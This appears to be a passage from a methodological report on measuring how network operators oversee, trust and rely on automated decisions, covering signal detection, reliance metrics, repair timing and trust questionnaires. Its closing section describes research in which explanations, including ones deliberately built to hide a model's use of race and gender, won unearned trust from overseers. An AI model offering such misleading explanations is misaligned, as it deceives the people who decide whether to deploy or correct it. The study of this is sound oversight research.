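The theory assumes that every automated decision makes the operator suspicious to some degree, and that the operator intervenes to reject it when suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong decisions arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct decisions arouse more than some wrong ones. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for correct and wrong decisions, z converts the rejection rate for either kind into the distance of its average suspicion above the threshold, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50 per cent gives 0, 84 per cent gives about 1, and 16 per cent gives about −1.

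Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. It is zero when operators reject right and wrong decisions equally often. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the centres, and a positive value means operators are reluctant to intervene. In the table above, Q has a d′ of 2.2 and R of 0.2, although they agree with the system equally often.

Suppose an operator starts with a d′ of 1 and a c of 0, and so rejects 69 per cent of wrong decisions and 31 per cent of right ones. A reassuring explanation might raise c to 0.5 without changing d′, so that the operator rejects 50 per cent of wrong decisions and 16 per cent of right ones. If one decision in ten is wrong, accuracy rises from 69 to 81 per cent, even though the operator misses more wrong decisions and is no better at telling them from right ones. An explanation that instead raised d′ to 1.5 and kept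 c at 0 would improve that ability, and the operator would reject 77 per cent of wrong decisions and 23 per cent of right ones.

The used-car results look like the first kind of change. People became more willing to accept recommendations but did not clearly get better at choosing which to accept. Calculated from the overall rates, d′ was 0.31 with the barest display and 0.38 with the fullest, while c rose from 0.31 to 0.56. If we treat all the decisions as independent, the change in d′ is about half its standard error, and the change in c is nearly four times its standard error.

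*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection to human oversight, treating a system's inaccurate or unfair outputs as the signals a person must detect. This is useful in practice because it separates low sensitivity from a high threshold, and the two probably need different remedies. Operators who cannot tell a wrong diagnosis from a correct one need better evidence or training. Operators who suspect the diagnosis is wrong but let it pass may need more time, or managers who do not punish false alarms.

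*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) measured both sensitivity and threshold in an experiment where 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Simulated AI advice was right 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between conditions, but thresholds did. The threshold, c, was 0.19 lower for people who saw recommendations than for people working alone, and 0.34 lower for those who also saw explanations and signs of uncertainty. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as people working alone. Participants who knew more about the task were more sensitive, but their thresholds were no different.

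The signal in that experiment was a theme, not an error by the AI system, so a lower threshold meant that people needed less evidence to say a theme was present. In a network test where the signal is a wrong automated decision, a lower threshold means that people intervene more often. Comparing values of c between experiments therefore requires checking what each one counted as a signal.

Small samples cause another difficulty, because z is infinite if an operator rejects none or all of the wrong decisions. A common correction adds half a rejection to each count and one decision to each total, but when wrong decisions are few, it can indicate sensitivity where the data show none. It would give operator P, who never rejected anything, a d′ of 0.85. A safer method is to fit a single probit regression to all the operators' decisions, allowing operators to differ, and use it to estimate d′ and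 c for each condition.

### Who changed their mind, and in which direction

H and F measure only final decisions, so they do not show whether the advice changed anybody's mind. Schemmer and colleagues address this with two measures that require operators to answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards.

Relative AI reliance is the share of operators who switched to the advice, out of those who were initially wrong and received correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share who kept their own answer, out of those who were initially right and received wrong advice. The table gives invented counts for two groups.

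| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Initially wrong, correct advice: moved to it | 30 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Initially right, wrong advice: resisted it | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 60% | 10% |
| Switched to the advice, all disagreements | 38 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Both groups switched to the system's answer 63 per cent of the time, but group A did much better in both kinds of disagreement. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also distinguishes how much people rely on a system from whether they should. The switching rate measures only how much they rely on it, as does the "weight of advice" that researchers use when answers are numbers.

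The two measures should be reported together because an explanation can improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone. But people who saw examples also had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0 and 24.6 per cent. If only the first result had been reported, the examples would have seemed to improve people's judgement when they had made the AI's advice more persuasive.

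Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the operator and the system start with the same answer, because nobody can tell whether the operator then relied on their own judgment or the system's advice. They developed the measures for simple choices. In a network with many routers, an operator can start with one wrong answer and receive a different wrong answer as advice. Neither measure covers that case, so the experimenter should count it separately.

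### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis sort the research into three views. Ten of their 22 studies take the "traditional" view, which compares the advice with the final decision. Another ten take the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues. Two take the "dominance" view, which assesses whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. The table applies each view to the incident in which B2 was at fault.

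| First answer → advice → final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2 → B2 → B2 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| B3 → B3 → B3 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| B3 → B2 → B2 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| B3 → B2 → B3 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
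| B2 → B3 → B3 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| B2 → B3 → B2 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |

The traditional view needs only the final decision, so it works with one-step protocols and with operators who supervise automation. However, it cannot show whether the advice caused an error. The appropriateness view can show this, but it omits the second row, where the operator and the system make the same mistake and customers still lose service. The dominance view keeps every combination, though its labels are awkward, since "beneficial over-reliance" describes an operator whom the system rightly persuaded.

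For a network test, the traditional view seems the best basis for the main result. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can serve as supporting measures wherever first answers are available. Agreement rates and switching rates, each reported in eight of the 22 studies, help describe behaviour but cannot replace the main or supporting measures.

### From rejection to repair

None of these measures covers what happens after the operator accepts or rejects a decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates monitoring, which it treats as signal detection, from intervention, which requires the opportunity, ability and resources to stop or change what a system does.

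After each rejection, the experimenter should record whether the operator found the right fault, whether the repair worked, and whether it harmed anything else. Diagnosis and repair need separate scores because either can succeed without the other. Isolating B2 stops the packet loss even if nobody knows why it failed, and an operator who correctly names B2 may then mistype the command.

A repair also has to last. *TSGuard* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault on Microsoft's Azure cloud that disappeared after a reboot and came back when the user's work resumed. The cause was a mismatch between two versions of a driver. *A Holistic View of AI-driven Network Incident Management* (Hamadanian, Arzani and colleagues) describes a failure at an Amazon service in Tokyo. Engineers removed the faulty devices, but the same failure appeared on others until they disabled a newly installed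 protocol. A test should keep traffic running for a while after each apparent repair and check neighbouring links for overload.

Sometimes the right response is to do nothing. In *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues examined 156 severe incidents on a platform that runs large language models. Engineers took no corrective action in 48 per cent of them, but somebody still had to confirm that none was needed. A test without such incidents would reward operators who always change something.

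The success rate is the number of successful interventions divided by the number of wrong automated decisions. Suppose operators face 40 wrong decisions, reject 24, find the true fault in 18, and repair 12 within the time limit without side effects. Their success rate is 30 per cent. Dividing by the 24 rejections would give 50 per cent, and would overstate success in a condition where operators challenged only the easiest errors. Publishing the count at every step shows how many failures occurred at rejection, diagnosis and repair.

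### Measuring time

Time to root cause ends when the operator correctly identifies the fault, and time to mitigation ends when users are no longer affected. Both measures should start at the first alert in every condition, because starting them after the operator finishes reading the recommendation would leave out the time spent on the explanation.

Hamadanian and colleagues report that cloud providers treat time to mitigation as their main indicator of efficiency and try to keep it within 30 minutes, but many incidents take far longer. Yang and colleagues analysed about 1,300 incidents from a year of operating Azure's clusters of GPUs, the processors used for AI. The median time to mitigation was 52.5 hours and the mean was 83.0 hours. The mean is higher because a few incidents can take weeks.

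The median describes a typical incident, while the mean reflects the total burden, here roughly 108,000 hours across all the incidents. On the platform that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, the median fell from 8 to 7 hours between April and May 2025, while the 75th percentile rose from 32 to 49 hours. A test should therefore report the median, the mean and an upper percentile. Comparing the logarithms of the times keeps one very long incident from dominating the result.

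Tests have time limits, so some incidents end before anybody repairs them. If the limit is 30 minutes, the experimenter knows only that these repairs would have taken longer than that. Statisticians call such times censored. Leaving out the unfinished incidents can reverse a result. If one group repairs nine faults in ten, including some slow ones, and another repairs only the five easiest, the second group will have the faster average repair. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a trial ends, includes the unfinished incidents. It produces a curve showing the share still unresolved at each minute. A simpler summary is the average outage within the limit, counting 30 minutes for each unresolved incident.

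The way a study scores unfinished decisions can also affect its error counts. Worledge and colleagues gave students ten minutes per case and automatically marked any unfinished legal requirement as satisfied, so a slow reviewer could appear to have approved a defective case. This rule would suit a test of supervised automation, where an action stands unless somebody stops it, but not a network where proposals wait for approval. In either case, the experimenter should record timeouts separately from deliberate acceptances.

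Speed should be measured together with correctness, because the fastest policy is to accept everything. Worledge and colleagues reported both. With the assistant, students checked each requirement 25.9 per cent faster and were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, so they did not save time by being careless. Because the comparison was with unaided students, these gains reflect the whole assistant and not its explanations alone. A network test should also separate incidents where the system was right from those where it was wrong, because an explanation might save two minutes when the system is right but delay recovery by twenty when it is wrong.

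### Weighting errors by cost

Missed failures and needless interventions rarely cost the same. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out the standard result that the best threshold depends on how common the signals are, how sensitive the observer is, and the costs and benefits of each outcome. For an operator, it reduces to a ratio:

β* = (share of right decisions × cost of a needless intervention) ÷ (share of wrong decisions × cost of a missed failure)

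The operator should intervene when the evidence is at least β* times as likely under a wrong decision as under a right one. The corresponding threshold is c = ln(β*) ÷ d′.

Suppose a missed failure adds 30 minutes of outage and a needless intervention adds five. If one decision in ten is wrong, β* is 1.5, and the best c for an operator with a d′ of 1 is 0.41, at which the operator catches 54 per cent of errors. If the experimenter seeds errors in a quarter of the decisions, β* falls to 0.5 and the best c to −0.69, at which the same operator catches 88 per cent. A threshold that is ideal in the test may therefore be too low for the job, so experimenters should calculate expected outage using the workplace's error rate.

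*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) states that a person working with an alarm system should use two thresholds, requiring less evidence of a problem when the system has raised an alarm than when it is silent. Operators who change their threshold in response to a good system are therefore not necessarily biased.

The exact costs of errors are often disputed, but a break-even figure can make them unnecessary. If the used-car rates held in a network where one decision in ten was wrong, the fullest display would lead to about 0.8 more missed failures per 100 decisions than the barest, and 8.6 fewer needless interventions. Its errors would cost less in total unless a missed failure cost more than about ten needless interventions. A missed failure could easily cost that much on a core router carrying a data centre's traffic. Errors also vary in severity,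 so it helps to report serious ones separately, as Worledge and colleagues did.

### The best achievable reliance

A cost-weighted score still needs something to compare it with. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) calculate how well a perfectly rational decision-maker could do by choosing between the person's initial answer and the system's, given the information available. They compare this benchmark with the better of always following the person and always following the system. The difference is the most that combining person and system could add.

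Suppose the operator and the system disagree in 100 incidents, and one of them is right each time. In 50 clear incidents, the system is right 45 times. In the other 50, which are ambiguous and where neighbouring routers show the same symptoms, it is right 15 times. Always following the system gives a baseline of 60 correct decisions. Following the system in clear incidents and the operator in ambiguous ones gives 80, which is the benchmark.

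Now suppose that operators follow the system in 40 of the clear incidents and 20 of the ambiguous ones, and that it succeeds at its usual rate in each group. They get 64 right. If they had chosen the best 60 incidents in which to follow it, they would have got 76 right. Of the 20 points available, operators lose four by following the system too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and 12 by following it in the wrong incidents, which is discrimination loss.

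Guo and colleagues define over-reliance as following a system more often than the rational decision-maker would. Accepting a wrong recommendation is not over-reliance in itself, since it can be reasonable if the evidence favoured that recommendation at the time.

An experiment can seem to recommend something different once we separate how often people follow a system from whether they follow it on the right cases. Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Explanations brought no clear improvement, and the researchers suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and confirmed that people followed the system too often, but found that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust the system less would have barely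 helped.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treat the recorded data as the whole truth. This lets the rational decision-maker choose almost as if it knew the outcomes, which can overstate discrimination loss. They reached the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases to get a more cautious benchmark. A network test would need enough comparable incidents to group in the same way.

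The calculation is also useful before a full test, when it can be run on answers from a small pilot. Guo and colleagues reanalysed another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews. The system was so much better than the participants that even perfect use of their judgement would have added very little, so no explanation could have made the combination much better than the system alone.

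## Measuring trust and linking it to behaviour

Operators can rely on a system without trusting it, so records of what they did cannot show what they believed at the time. Experimenters have to ask them, usually with a questionnaire.

### The main questionnaires

A trust questionnaire is a set of statements or questions, called items, that people rate on a numbered scale. Researchers average the ratings into a score, on the theory that several imperfect items measure an attitude better than one.

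The most widely used trust questionnaire is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes how the researchers built it. They collected words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires, and seven graduate students in linguistics or English helped them remove irrelevant and ambiguous words and add others. Another 120 people rated how closely each of the resulting 96 words was related to trust or distrust. In a further study, people judged how similar pairs of words were. The researchers then sorted the words into clusters and wrote the 12 items from them.

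Muir and Moray (1996) instead based their items on theory. Psychologists studying couples had proposed that trust grows from predictability to dependability and finally to faith, and Muir and Moray added competence, responsibility and reliability. Faith here means expecting the system to handle new situations, such as a kind of router fault that nobody at the centre has seen. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) used eight of Muir and Moray's items alongside the 12-item scale.

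Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (2018) has 19 items in six groups. Each group has its own score, so a researcher can see whether an explanation made a system seem more predictable without making it seem more competent. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) introduced the most recent of the four, a three-item version of the 12-item scale, for studies that need frequent ratings.

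| Questionnaire | Sample items | Scoring | What it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues, 12 items | "I am wary of the system"; "The system is dependable" | 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely) | Distrust (items 1–5); trust, including reliability, integrity and familiarity (items 6–12) |
| Muir and Moray, eight items | Can you count on it to do its job? Does it respond similarly in similar circumstances? | Out of 100 in the study by Yang and colleagues | Competence, predictability, dependability, responsibility, reliability, faith and overall trust |
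| Körber, 19 items | "The system reacts unpredictably"; "I can rely on the system" | 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | Reliability, predictability, familiarity, the developers' intentions, general propensity to trust, and trust itself |
| Short scale, three items | "I am confident in the AI assistant"; "The AI assistant is reliable"; "I can trust the AI assistant" | 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely) | Confidence and reliability, but not distrust |

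Each of these scales has weaknesses in how it was developed. *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), an expert review in the HRI Scale Database, reports that two items in Körber's questionnaire were added after the analysis was finished. The same database's review of the 12-item scale notes that its developers tested single words and may never have tested the sentences they made from them.

Scores from different trust questionnaires are not interchangeable. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compared the 12-item scale with another trust scale and concluded that they measure different things. A centre that wants to track trust over several years should therefore use the same questionnaire throughout.

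A study should also change a validated questionnaire's wording as little as possible. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) cautions that altering a validated survey can easily undo its validation. Even replacing "the system" with "the diagnosis system" could have this effect. Network staff have no obvious questionnaire of their own to use instead. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2015), Hill and Donaldson proposed developing one for system administrators, but it concerned whether computing infrastructure was secure, not whether automated decisions were right.

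### One dimension or two

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites because the more strongly a word was related to trust, the less strongly it was related to distrust (a correlation of about −0.95). Users of their scale therefore often reverse the five distrust items, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12 items into a single score.

But that correlation was across words. It shows that people consider words for distrust to be the opposite of words for trust, which doesn't rule out someone feeling both towards the same system. An administrator could easily be confident in a system's diagnosis of broken links but wary of it whenever several neighbouring routers show the same symptoms.

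Studies of how people fill in the scale favour two dimensions, trust and distrust. In *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), 1,485 people each watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system performed well and the other failed, for instance by giving wrong answers to simple questions. Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, which is strong but far from perfect. A model with two dimensions fitted the responses clearly better than a model with one, scoring 0.103 rather than 0.157 on a measure of misfit, but both missed the target of below 0.06.

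Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, reached the same conclusion using 503 questionnaires from six US Army studies in which people worked with an automated agent to find targets. The item about familiarity with the system fitted poorly with the rest, which makes sense because an operator can distrust a system precisely because they know it well.

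The two dimensions could still be an artefact of wording, because all five distrust items are negative statements, which people sometimes misread or answer differently. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but advise against combining the scores. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also found two dimensions, but its researchers still used a single average because answers to the 12 items were so consistent.

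It seems best to report trust and distrust separately when testing explanations. An explanation might make operators less suspicious of a system without making them more confident in it, and a single average would not show which of the two had changed. Readers who want a combined score can still calculate it from the separate ones.

### Internal consistency and bias

Researchers usually report how well the items of a questionnaire agree with each other, using Cronbach's alpha. If all items vary by similar amounts, it is

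α = k·r ÷ [1 + (k − 1)·r]

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. Alpha is 0 if the items are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step. By convention, 0.7 or more is acceptable.

In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested explanations in software for building AI models. They reported an alpha of 0.60 for four groups of trust items and called that value questionable. Alpha rises with the number of items, so 0.60 would mean an average correlation between items of 0.33 on a three-item questionnaire but only 0.11 on a 12-item one.

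The trust items covered familiarity, predictability, confidence and a general propensity to trust machines. These need not correlate, so the low alpha may mean that the items measured several things rather than that the 20 participants answered carelessly. Either way, their average is hard to interpret. Inconsistent ratings also make real relationships with behaviour harder to detect. If alpha is taken as the reliability of the score, a true correlation of 0.50 between trust and reliance would be observed as about 0.39.

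Adapting questionnaire items can make them much less consistent with one another. In *In AI We Trust?*, Ashoori and Weisz (2019) reworded published items to suit hypothetical decisions about meal plans and prison sentences. Alpha was 0.90 for one group of items but 0.11 for another, even though both items in the second group asked whether people understood the process. Ashoori and Weisz dropped that group from the analysis. A short pilot with a few administrators can reveal such a problem before the main test.

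A high alpha does not guarantee a good questionnaire. The short scale's alpha of 0.97 implies an average correlation above 0.9 between its three items, so they are nearly redundant. Respondents can also answer consistently but too favourably. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the original 12-item scale is skewed towards positive ratings. At least 100 reports had already used it unaltered.

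If this bias is the same in every condition, it should largely cancel out in a comparison between operators who saw explanations and those who did not. It matters much more when a single average of 5 out of 7 is taken as evidence that staff trust the new system. The order of the items could also affect the answers, since the original questionnaire puts all five distrust items first. Every condition should use the same order, or the software should shuffle the items separately for each operator.

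Tired people answer questionnaires carelessly, especially when they have to fill them in repeatedly. Wright and colleagues discarded questionnaires that had the same answer to all 12 items, contained contradictory answers, or were finished in under six seconds. Such rules belong in the registered plan.

### The system, the decision and oneself

Operators can take "Do you trust it?" to mean the system in general or the recommendation on the screen, and their answer depends partly on how good they think they are at the task. Studies need to ask about these three things separately.

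| What the operator rates | When | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | Before the test and at the end | "I can trust the diagnosis system." (1 = not at all, 7 = extremely) |
| Distrust of the system | Before the test and at the end | "I am wary of the diagnosis system." (same scale) |
| Trust in this decision | Each incident, before the result is known | "How likely is it that isolating B3 is the right action?" (0–100%) |
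| Confidence in oneself | Each incident, before the recommendation if possible | "How likely is it that you would find the faulty router without the system?" (0–100%) |

Strictly speaking, the question about isolating B3 measures a belief, which comes just before trust in Lee and See's sequence. Its advantage is that the experimenter can check the answer against what was wrong with the network, whereas no fact about B2 or B3 could show that a rating of 5 out of 7 for "I can trust the diagnosis system" was too high.

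Researchers have developed separate scales for trust in a particular situation. Holthausen's *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* found situational trust to be distinct from general trust. In the video experiment by Scharowski and colleagues, situational trust correlated at 0.85 with the trust score from the 12-item scale. The two scales seem to measure nearly the same thing there, but viewers had seen each system in only one short clip, so the two kinds of trust had little chance to diverge. An operator who has worked through 20 incidents with a system can think highly of it and still doubt its latest diagnosis.

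Self-confidence matters because, in earlier experiments that Yang and colleagues cite, people used automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. A veteran and a newcomer might both give the B3 recommendation a 60 per cent chance of being right, but only the veteran would reject it, being more confident in their own judgement. Without the question about self-confidence, their trust would seem unrelated to what they did.

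All these questions depend on the operator having something to lose. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a review of experimental methods, found that studies often don't include every element of trust, one of which is vulnerability. Someone who risks nothing by following a recommendation may only be rating how clever the system looks. Penalties for simulated outages help give participants something to lose, and also help motivate them.

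### When to ask

Ratings taken before the test measure how trusting operators already are. Yang and colleagues began with items such as "My tendency to trust machines/automated technologies is high", and people who scored higher still reported more trust at the end. An early rating lets the experimenter adjust for chance differences between small groups. The questions should be about machines, because in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, a general tendency to trust other people mostly had no significant relationship with trust in the AI system.

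Ratings taken after each incident show how trust changes. Yang and colleagues had 75 people pick out pictures they had seen before, with advice from an automated aid. After each of 40 rounds, participants learned whether their final answer was right and then rated their trust on a slider from 0 to 100. Trust rose by 1 to 2 points after correct advice and fell by about 4 or 5 after wrong advice.

How far trust fell also depended on the result. People who let wrong advice change their right answer lowered their trust by 5.0 points, while those who kept their right answer lowered it by 3.7, even though the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. A rating given after the result is known therefore reflects both the operator's view of the system and how the incident turned out, and it cannot explain a decision the operator had already made.

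To link trust to an action, the experimenter needs a trust rating from before the result. Asking before the operator acts may prompt second thoughts, while asking just afterwards lets operators adjust the rating to fit what they have done. Asking just afterwards is probably better, because it doesn't affect the action, at least in the first incident. Leaving the questions out for a randomly chosen group of operators would show whether being asked changes later decisions.

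A further rating after a failure helps in studying recovery, such as whether operators who had an explanation regain their trust sooner. Such ratings are another reason to fix the positions of the seeded errors, because a group that happened to meet its errors together just before a questionnaire would appear to distrust the system more. In *User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Conway and colleagues, 2017), 21 people judged whether drinking glasses were faulty, with advice from simulated quality monitors. Three wrong recommendations in a row reduced trust by more than three times as much as one did.

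End-of-test ratings are the least disruptive, but they come too late to show which incidents mattered. Participants also need enough experience with the system before they give them. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, ratings took around 20 rounds to settle, and ratings of a network system that handles many kinds of fault could easily take longer. Some participants found 30 rounds of rating too many, and the researchers suggested asking only every third time.

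The three-item scale is a reasonable choice for repeated ratings of trust in the system as a whole. It predicted people's stated intention to use an AI assistant about as well as the full scale did, but its developers did not test whether it predicts actual use. A single question is enough to measure trust in the current decision, because it asks about only one thing.

Asking operators who supervise automation about a particular action would draw their attention to it. They should rate the system as a whole at intervals during the shift and answer questions about particular actions only afterwards.

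### Joining ratings to actions

The record of each incident should contain the operator, the condition, the ratings, whether the recommendation was right, whether the operator accepted it, rejected it or ran out of time, and the outcome of any repair. Ideally, half the operators get the right recommendation for each incident and half get the wrong one, so that right and wrong recommendations are compared on equally hard incidents.

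The analysis can begin by comparing each operator's ratings of right and wrong recommendations. If an operator's ratings average 75 per cent for right ones and 74 per cent for wrong ones, they give almost no indication of which to reject. Another simple measure is the percentage of all pairs of one right and one wrong recommendation in which the operator rated the right one higher, with ties counting as half. Chance would give 50 per cent. The measure works even if one operator never gives a rating above 60 per cent and another never gives one below it.

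The next step is to check whether each operator's ratings vary with their actions. Suppose one operator gives an average trust rating of 85 and accepts 95 per cent of recommendations, while another averages 55 and accepts 70 per cent. Between these two operators, higher trust goes with greater reliance. But if each operator's ratings are just as high for the recommendations they reject as for those they accept, the ratings help predict only which operator accepts more recommendations, not which recommendations either will reject.

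A regression can estimate the two relationships separately:

log-odds of accepting = operator's baseline + w × (this rating − operator's average rating) + a × (operator's average rating)

The coefficient w shows whether operators are more likely to accept recommendations they rate higher than they usually do, and a shows whether operators who give higher ratings overall also accept more recommendations. A correlation that pools all the decisions mixes the two relationships.

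Yu and colleagues recorded a trust rating and an action in every round, as this analysis requires, but they averaged both across all 21 people and smoothed the averages over ten rounds at a time before correlating them. The correlation between trust and reliance was 0.98 for a monitor that was right 70 per cent of the time, 0.67 for one that was right 80 per cent of the time, and 0.06 at 90 per cent. These correlations measure whether the group's trust and reliance changed together during the session, so they are not evidence that any individual rejected the recommendations they trusted least. Neighbouring points on the smoothed curves also share most of their data, so the correlations are less certain than they look.

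Yu and colleagues also rescaled each person's ratings so that their lowest became 0 and their highest became 1. This removes differences in how people use the scale, but it exaggerates small changes. If someone only answered 6 or 7, a one-point change becomes a change from 0 to 1. Subtracting each operator's average, as in the regression above, avoids this.

Even a strong relationship between trust and action within operators does not prove that trust caused the action. An obvious fault would both raise the trust rating and make acceptance more likely. The experimenter controls only who sees an explanation, so the firmest conclusions are about the explanation's effects.

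A second regression, with the rating of the current decision as its outcome, can test this:

rating = operator's baseline + incident's baseline + r × (right) + e × (explained) + x × (right and explained)

Each term in brackets is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it does not. The coefficient e is how much explanations change ratings of wrong recommendations, and x is how much they widen the gap between right and wrong ones. In this invented example, the system is right nine times in ten:

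| Average rating | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B | Explanation C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 70 | 80 | 72 | 82 |
| Wrong recommendations | 60 | 70 | 42 | 52 |
| Gap | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Overall average | 69 | 79 | 69 | 79 |

Suppose explanation A raises operators' trust in all of a system's outputs equally. Explanation B leaves average trust unchanged but helps operators tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. Explanation C raises average trust as much as A does and also helps operators tell the outputs apart. A study that reported only average trust would rate A and C the same and conclude that B had no effect.

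The experimenter should then run the same comparison on actions, using d′ and c. If an explanation widens the gap in ratings but leaves d′ unchanged, operators are noticing bad recommendations without acting on what they notice. If neither changes, the explanation probably hasn't helped them judge whether the recommendation is right.

### What an average rating shows about calibration

Average ratings can show whether people trust more reliable systems more. Yang and colleagues assigned people to aids that were right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. After the last round, average trust on the slider was 57, 74 and 82 respectively, so people had evidently noticed the difference in reliability.

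None of the three trust scores is an estimate of how often the aid is right, so a score of 8 points below 90 does not mean that people with the best aid trusted it 8 points too little. The gap also depends on the scale. Just after the experiment, the same people averaged 65 on the 12-item scale and 72 on Muir and Moray's items, both out of 100, which would make the gap 25 or 18 points.

Asking operators for the probability that the system is right avoids this difficulty, but the average answer can still mislead. If half the operators say 100 per cent and half say 80, the average is correct for a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, but every operator is wrong by 10 percentage points. An accurate average also does not show that operators can tell which recommendations are wrong.

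In the drinking-glass experiment, for example, average trust at the end had a correlation of 0.9996 with accuracy across the four monitors. But participants saw only the monitor's recommendation, not the glass, before deciding, so they had no evidence that could have revealed that a particular recommendation was wrong.

To check calibration case by case, the experimenter can group recommendations by how likely operators thought each one was to be right. If operators are well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the recommendations they rated near 80 per cent should be right. A test with five seeded errors per operator is too small to do this for each person, so the groups have to combine operators, and one person's overconfidence can cancel out another's underconfidence. The ratings must also be judged against the error rate in the test. Operators who have learned that a quarter of the test recommendations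 are wrong should give lower ratings than they would at work, where perhaps one in ten is wrong.

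## How trust ratings mislead

A network operations centre can use a questionnaire to measure operators' attitudes accurately and still choose the wrong explanation. The centre wants operators to correct more of the system's errors, but their trust can rise or fall without that happening. The best-known demonstrations date from 2019 to 2021, when researchers mostly tested mock-ups and simple classifiers with very short explanations. These studies predate the fluent rationales that language models now write, and later experiments have supported some of their findings and complicated others.

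### Trust that the system has not earned

People sometimes respond to the presence of a reason without weighing it. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only a few pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed if they were given no reason, and 94 per cent agreed if they were told the researcher was in a rush. Almost as many, 93 per cent, agreed when the only reason was "because I have to make copies".

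In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect with a mock-up nutrition app. They asked 30 people to choose meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebo explanations such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

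Two of the ten people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, as did nine who saw placebo explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Nobody in the first group chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

These groups are too small to establish the size of the effect. The placebo also contained a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, which may have persuaded people more than the word "because". Salad was not clearly a mistake for someone trying to lose weight, so the choices show that people complied with the recommendation, not that they over-relied on it.

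Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, got the opposite result when people judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants saw bogus explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI had reached its prediction. They were less likely to follow the AI than participants who saw no explanation, and people tended towards their own intuitive choices. Perhaps people have firmer opinions about songs than about an algorithm's meal plans. If so, empty explanations may most influence operators without a view of their own, such as a new administrator facing an unfamiliar fault.

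The uninformative explanation described earlier is the best check for this problem, because it shows how much more people trust a system just for giving a reason.

Explanations with real content can also produce unearned trust. A short list of rules can match nearly all of a system's outputs while citing different factors from the ones the system uses, if the two sets of factors are correlated. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) exploited this in *How do I fool you?*. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether defendants released on bail would flee or reoffend. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include past jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but left out jail terms and missed court dates, and wrote three simplified explanations that matched its predictions 97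 to 99 per cent of the time.

Next, 41 of the students saw either the model itself or one of the explanations, and said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the model, 9 per cent said yes, as did 10 per cent of those whose explanation mentioned race and gender. The figure was 70 per cent when the explanation left these out, and 88 per cent when it also cited jail terms and missed court dates. Each percentage comes from only about ten people, but the gap between 10 and 70 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance. The students judged whether to deploy the model, not whether to accept its individual decisions.

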